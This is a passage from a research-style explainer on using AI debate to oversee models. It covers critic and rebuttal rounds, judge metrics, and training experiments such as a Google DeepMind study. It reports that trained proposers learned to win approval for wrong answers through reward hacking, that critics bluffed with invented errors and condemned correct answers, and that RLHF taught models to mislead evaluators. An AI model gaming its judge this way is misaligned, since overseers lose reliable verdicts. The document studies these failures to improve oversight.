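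Rebuttals had the most potential to change verdicts with the smaller Qwen models, where an objection meant only a 67% chance that the answer was wrong. A reply that proposers were twice as likely to give when they were right as when they were wrong would have been almost enough to reverse the verdict. The later speeches changed 132 of 988 verdicts with these models, 104 of them from rejection to acceptance. But the net change in error implies that about 67 of the 132 changes corrected a mistake and 65 introduced one, so the speeches barely improved the judge's accuracy.

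These results show that a developer using current models for a single verdict can often stop after the critique. But the debaters had no training in rebuttal and could not change sides once the critic had chosen its stance, so the results can't show how useful a rebuttal from a trained debater would be.

### The dispute over macro-F1

Julian Michael, who led the earlier study of human debaters, objected that macro-F1 might exaggerate the benefit of debate. The measure favours judges who accept and reject in similar proportions, and consultancy tends to make judges accept too readily.

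Suppose that half of the answers are right. A judge who accepts a random half of them gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who accepts a random 90% gets only 0.40, although both are right equally often. Debate could therefore raise macro-F1 just by making a judge accept fewer answers, without improving the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers avoided plain accuracy because a judge who accepts every answer looks competent when most answers are right. In the Opus pairing, for example, such a judge would be right about 61% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

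The larger Qwen judge accepted 79.0% of answers in debate and 86.4% in consultancy, but this difference explains very little of the measured gain of 14 points. Random judges with the same acceptance rates would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, a difference of about one point.

Debate also beat consultancy significantly in all three successful pairings on Youden's J, which is the judge's catch rate minus its false alarm rate and is zero for any judge who guesses at random. For the larger Qwen pairing, the published error rates imply that J rose from about 0.35 to 0.62.

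This answers the objection about random acceptance, but J, like t − f, gives right and wrong answers equal weight however common they are. For a developer who counts wrong verdicts, the relevant measure is plain accuracy, which was higher than under consultancy by 10.8 percentage points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pairing. Balanced accuracy, which also weights the two classes equally, rose by 14.3 points in the Qwen pairing. The gain in plain accuracy was smaller because debate mostly helped with wrong answers, which were only about a quarter of the total.

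Michael also doubted that the format was adversarial debate, because the critic chooses its side by reasoning about the answer. The researchers agreed that it is not adversarial and said they wanted to train models in both kinds of game. The measured catch rates and false alarm rates may therefore not hold for a critic that gains only when the judge rejects the answer.

### How information can hurt a real judge

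Free information never raises a Bayes-optimal judge's expected error, because that judge can ignore it. A real judge may not know when to ignore a message, and can lose accuracy by overrating it or by relying on it instead of checking the answer.

Judges can easily give persuasive text too much weight. In the study by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately when debaters presented only quotations than when they also made arguments. The arguments helped the debater with the wrong answer explain away the evidence, though the debaters may also have chosen different quotations when they could not comment on them. In the study by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 without an induced belief was right about 85% of the time before a debate and 79% after it, but the drop was not quite statistically significant.

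One-sided text can also make a judge worse. When the critic experiments were later extended to competition mathematics, all three judges did worse after reading the proposer's defence (consultancy) than after seeing the answer alone. The gpt-oss judge's macro-F1 was 0.750 with the answer alone, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.746 with full debate. Debate beat consultancy only because consultancy had made the judge worse, and it did not improve on the answer alone.

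An experiment published in April 2026 found that even letting a judge check facts can hurt. The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to write descriptions of three imaginary worlds and 106 questions that each required combining several facts. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the relevant description and debated for three rounds, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge could not read the description, but could ask another model, the oracle, whether the text supported particular claims, and the oracle answered yes, no or not addressed.

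The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, depending on how many questions the judge could ask.

| Judge | 0 questions | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

The first four columns cover 318 debates each, but the last covers only 39. A judge with a true error rate of up to about 7% could plausibly make no errors in 39 debates, so the last result does not show that twenty questions are better than none.

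The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without questions and wrongly with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the judge had asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the oracle had rejected the claim. For example, the judge asked whether the text said that someone had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and did not mention a dispute, but the oracle answered no. In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, the judge had asked about a claim by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant. When the oracle confirmed the claim, the judge took this as support for the debater's whole argument.

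By Bayes' rule, these replies should have counted for little. Without questions, the larger judge was right 98.1% of the time, so the odds in favour of its verdict averaged about 52 to 1. A single reply should overturn a typical verdict only if it is more than 52 times as likely when the verdict is wrong as when it is right. A "no" that can result from one unsupported detail is far weaker evidence than that, and confirmation of an irrelevant fact has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The larger judge made so few errors that an imperfect check could introduce many more than it could correct.

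The experimenter doubted that the result reveals a deep weakness of debate. A better oracle might prevent the false rejections, and the larger judge was already less easily swayed by irrelevant facts. But people also misread fact-checks and trust a speaker too much for getting minor details right, so stronger reasoning may not fully solve the problem.

### More judges instead of more rounds

If a judge errs by misreading a transcript, adding another judge may help more than adding another round of debate. Real judges make different mistakes, and a vote can cancel some of them out. Bayes-optimal judges with the same background knowledge would all reach the same verdict on a transcript, so a vote among them would add nothing.

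Khan and colleagues combined the verdicts of up to six people on each question, giving more weight to those more confident. This raised accuracy after debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. They could not tell how much of the gain came from correcting the judges' mistakes and how much from averaging over stronger and weaker performances by the debaters.

In Carro and colleagues' study, human judges were most accurate with weighted voting, where accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. This gain of 19.5 percentage points compares with 16.3 for people judging alone, so most of the improvement came from the debate itself. None of the voting or discussion methods significantly improved the accuracy of groups of AI judges, even with more judges. When copies of one model discussed a debate, a lone correct judge gave up its answer more often than a lone incorrect judge corrected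 its answer. The opposite happened in groups of different models.

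## Rounds in training, where debaters adapt to the judge

The debaters in those experiments did not learn from the verdicts. When a developer uses verdicts as rewards, the proposer learns to write answers the judge accepts, and the critic learns to write critiques that make the judge reject them. The prior error probability p, the catch rate t and the false alarm rate f all depend on what the debaters currently write, so their values describe only one stage of training.

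### Why p, t and f drift

Suppose 30% of the calendar programs are wrong: 25% contain a plain error and 5% a subtle one. The critic catches 90% of the plain errors and 30% of the subtle ones, so it catches 80% of all errors. Training discourages plain errors much more, because they lead to rejection more often. If training reduces plain errors to 5% of programs and leaves subtle ones at 5%, p falls from 0.30 to 0.10. The catch rate also falls, from 80% to 60%, although the critic has not changed.

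In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when 15 language models checked one another's answers. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from the weak model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones made a mistake early and then reasoned consistently from it.

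This compares different models, not one model at two stages of training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is closer to the second comparison. Training on an imperfect reward made human evaluators approve more wrong answers, and the increase was much larger than when the reward was for true correctness. A developer therefore has to keep measuring t during training. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) recommends testing a checker on the errors of the model it will check, because a checker that easily catches artificial errors may still miss the model's own.

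A critic that gains only from rejections learns to stop agreeing, which raises the false alarm rate. Suppose the critic turns a share g of its agreements into objections, whether or not the program is right. Then t rises to t + g(1 − t) and f rises to f + g(1 − f), so the difference between them is multiplied by 1 − g. The table shows the critic's stance at four stages, assuming the judge always knows the current rates.

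| Stage | p | t | f | Probability of error after an objection | Wrong verdicts without critic | Wrong verdicts with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 87% | 30% | 9.5% |
| Proposer has improved | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 57% | 10% | 8.5% |
| Critic turns a tenth of its agreements into objections | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.145 | 33% | 10% | 10% |
| Critic always objects | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

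At the start of training, the critic's stance has some value to the judge until the critic objects in about a third of the cases where it would otherwise have agreed. After the proposer has improved, objecting in just 2% of such cases makes the stance worthless. The content of the critique may still help the judge.

A judge that does not learn and keeps rejecting every program that draws an objection is wrong 17% of the time in the third stage and 90% in the fourth.

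Some training experiments avoid part of this drift by design. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a gain in judge accuracy, while earlier attempts to train debaters had found no significant gain. But its debaters had to defend wrong answers half the time, so p stayed at 0.5 however much they learned.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study in which p could change. They trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both proposer and critic. They did not train the judge, a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and each debater's reward was its share of the votes.

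The task was competition mathematics, similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The proposer started slightly below that level, so p was a little over one third, but the proposer soon overtook the judge.

The study compared debates with and without a rebuttal to a baseline in which the judge saw only the answer. Another run based the model's reward on the true answers, to show roughly how much it could learn from a reliable reward. The other runs used the true answers only to measure results. At deployment, Kenton and colleagues would keep only the proposer's first answer, as they explain in their post about the study, so the critique matters only through its effect on training.

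| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees the answer only | 72.6% |
| Judge who sees the answer and a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critique closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. That percentage is uncertain because the gap is less than five points and the last row comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that the critique raised the peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

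The results after the peak matter more, because a developer who has no true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall. With a critique, accuracy stayed close to its peak, but without one it fell while the reward kept rising, which is called reward hacking. Training with a critique is therefore much safer, since it doesn't require stopping at the right moment.

The study tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is correct and 0 when verdicts are unrelated to whether answers are right. The coefficient fell steadily without a critique and stayed stable for much longer with one. It also depends on p, so a judge who catches 80% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones scores 0.58 at p = 0.35 and 0.54 at p = 0.25. This effect is small, and p was similar under the two protocols at their peaks, so p can't explain why their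 coefficients diverged.

Without a critic, the proposer learned to present wrong answers in ways that won the judge's approval. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer still took shortcuts but did much less to win approval for wrong answers.

The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when instructed to confirm correct answers. It learned to point out real gaps in the reasoning, but also to quibble about the problem's wording. With these quibbles, it sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

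### Limits on the critic

This balance depended on restricting the critic. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer, the critic won almost every debate and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge was biased towards long critiques, and the critic could adapt its attack to an answer the proposer could no longer change. The proposer can't learn which answers are right if the judge rejects right and wrong answers alike.

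Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented the collapse, though at 150 words the critic still occasionally dominated. The limits applied only to the text the judge read, so the critic could reason privately at any length. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They acknowledge that a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

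Another test suggests that the critic could detect more than it could convey to the judge. It learned to classify fixed answers reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too unlikely to change its first opinion.

### Why the rebuttal helped only a weaker judge

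In preliminary runs with the standard judge, Kenton and colleagues found no advantage in adding a rebuttal. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge's verdicts tracked correctness best with a critique and a rebuttal, next best with a critique alone, and worst with neither. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. The proposer trained with the weakened judge, a critique and a rebuttal was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge and a critique alone.

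One explanation is that a round is worth more to a judge who starts with more errors. An example with p = 0.3 shows how this could work. A critic has t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, and a rebuttal to its objection succeeds for 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Two judges first inspect the answer themselves. One misjudges 5% of answers and the other 40%, and these mistakes are independent of the debaters'. If both then use Bayes' rule, they reach wrong verdicts at these rates:

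| What the judge reads | Judge who misjudges 5% on inspection | Judge who misjudges 40% on inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 5% | 30% |
| Answer and critique | 5% | 20% |
| Answer, critique and rebuttal | 5% | 12% |

The second judge's error in the first row is 30% because accepting every answer is more accurate than relying on such a poor inspection. The proposer is equally good in both columns, so the whole difference between the columns comes from what the judges can work out alone.

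But the experiment weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its writing to fifty words, which made it worse at checking a critique as well as at solving the problem. The critic relied heavily on bluffs, including invented errors, and easily swayed this judge. The rebuttal may have helped mainly by undoing the harm these bluffs caused, which a Bayes-optimal judge would not have suffered. After reading a rebuttal, the weakened judge did focus more on the mathematics.

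A cleaner test would vary p and keep the judge the same. The study comes closest to this in runs where the proposer was instructed to give wrong answers, which made p much higher at the start. With the standard judge, a critique stabilized training about as well as it did under normal instructions, but not noticeably better. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the proposer learned to ignore the instructions about a fifth of the way through training. These runs also did not test a rebuttal with the standard judge.

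### Selecting arguments instead of training debaters

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) at the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training with a method that takes less compute. For each question, they sampled 50 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge estimated the probability that the answer was right. To imitate training the proposer, they selected the answer with the highest estimate out of several. To imitate training the critic, they selected the most damaging critique.

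The 28 main questions were programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs that the model usually got wrong. When the judge saw only the answers, selecting more strongly for answers it approved of lowered accuracy on the programming problems. Adding a critique reversed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. The rebuttal also helped on the puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs. For proofs, giving the proposer more room to think worked better than debate.

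The critics were told never to concede, so any benefit had to come from the content of their critiques. In one example, the judge gave a wrong program a 59% chance of being correct after reading a critique that failed to find a counterexample, and a zero chance after reading one that calculated a counterexample.

Choosing the most damaging critique made no significant difference overall. This seems to conflict with the Google DeepMind study, where preliminary runs with critics that did not train did no better than runs without a critic. The difference may come from the method, because picking the best of at most 20 answers can't discover a trick that the model almost never uses, or carry a trick from one question to the next. A proposer in training can do both, so it may learn to defeat a critic that does not train.

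### A critic with the last word

Another 2026 experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, used reinforcement learning and found that the critic misled the judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. The longer version of the debate had an answer, a critique, a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic.

After about 50 training steps in that version, the judge began to reject far more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every answer in emphatic language, sometimes after agreeing with it in its first message, and the proposer could not respond to the last attack. Yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising. With the weaker judge, its final accuracy fell between that of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one trained on true answers.

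With a second copy of Qwen3-30B as the judge, the protocols gave similar results. That judge could already classify answers almost perfectly, so debate could correct few errors. This fits the idea that a round is worth more when the judge starts with more errors, though changing the judge reintroduces the earlier confound. The accuracy results also come from a single random seed.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment | The concurrent experiment |
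|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Selection among samples | Reinforcement learning |
| Last message in the longest debate | Proposer's rebuttal | Proposer's rebuttal | Critic's reply |
| Limit on critiques | 50 to 150 words | One to three paragraphs | 768 tokens |
| Private reasoning | Long | None | At most 768 tokens |
| Room to improve at the start | Considerable | Considerable | Little |

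With so many differences, we can't attribute the critic's behaviour to any one of them. The message order and the looser limit on critiques are plausible causes, since both give the critic more chances to sway the judge.

### Accurate verdicts and useful rewards

The concurrent experiment's judge became less accurate while the proposer kept improving. Arcadia Alignment explains that the proposer can improve as long as the judge favours right answers on average. Suppose a harsh judge rejects 95% of wrong programs and 70% of right ones. At p = 0.3, this judge is wrong about half of the time, while a judge who accepts everything is wrong only 30% of the time. But the harsh judge gives right programs an average reward of 0.30 and wrong ones 0.05, so training favours the right ones. The lenient judge gives every program a reward of 1, so the proposer learns nothing.

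Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this difference for a common training method that compares several answers to the same question. If the reward is 0 or 1, the difference is the judge's catch rate minus its false alarm rate. In their model, accuracy rises when the difference is positive, stays the same when it is zero and falls when it is negative. A smaller positive difference slows learning but does not change the final accuracy. They found the same boundary at zero when they used artificially corrupted rewards to train a small model to write Python.

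*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes a similar measure, the agent score difference, which is the score an AI gets for arguing for the true answer minus the score it gets for arguing for the false one. Suppose a judge gives the AI's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false. With logarithmic scores, the difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. The judge would accept the answer in both cases, but the AI still scores higher when it argues for the true one.

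They tested the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and scores based on squared error, where the largest possible difference is 2. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, an unaided judge 1.24, and consultancy 0.28 to 0.37. Increasing the number of turns from two to four had no significant effect, perhaps because the problems were simple. The test also assumes that a model instructed to defend a false answer behaves like one that has learned to deceive.

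A critique that never changes a verdict can therefore still help in training. At p = 0.05, the judge accepts every program with or without the thorough critic (t = 0.8, f = 0.05), so right and wrong programs both earn 1 if the verdict is the reward. But suppose the reward is the judge's probability that the program is right, which is 0.989 after silence and 0.543 after an objection. The average rewards are then

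right programs: 0.95 × 0.989 + 0.05 × 0.543 = 0.967

wrong programs: 0.20 × 0.989 + 0.80 × 0.543 = 0.632

The difference is 0.33, whereas every program would earn 0.95 without the critic. Kenton and colleagues used the share of eight votes as a reward, which can work similarly if the judge's votes become more divided as its confidence falls.

The same calculation for the four stages of training in the first table gives these results:

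| Stage | Reduction in wrong verdicts | Reward difference if the verdict is the reward | Reward difference if the probability is the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.5 points | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Proposer has improved | 1.5 points | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Critic turns a tenth of its agreements into objections | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Critic always objects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second stage, the critique hardly improves the verdicts, but it still leads to much higher rewards for correct programs than for incorrect ones. In the third stage, the rewards for correct and incorrect programs differ only if they are based on probability. A developer who judged the critique by verdict accuracy alone might drop it while it was still useful for training.

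These differences are averages, and a few wrong answers that earn high rewards can still ruin training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and found that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger can make its accuracy stall or collapse. In one controlled test, a checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained a particular word. The trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker didn't have this flaw. So a critique that lowers the reward for such answers can be very valuable in training, even if the answers are too rare at first to affect the judge's overall accuracy.
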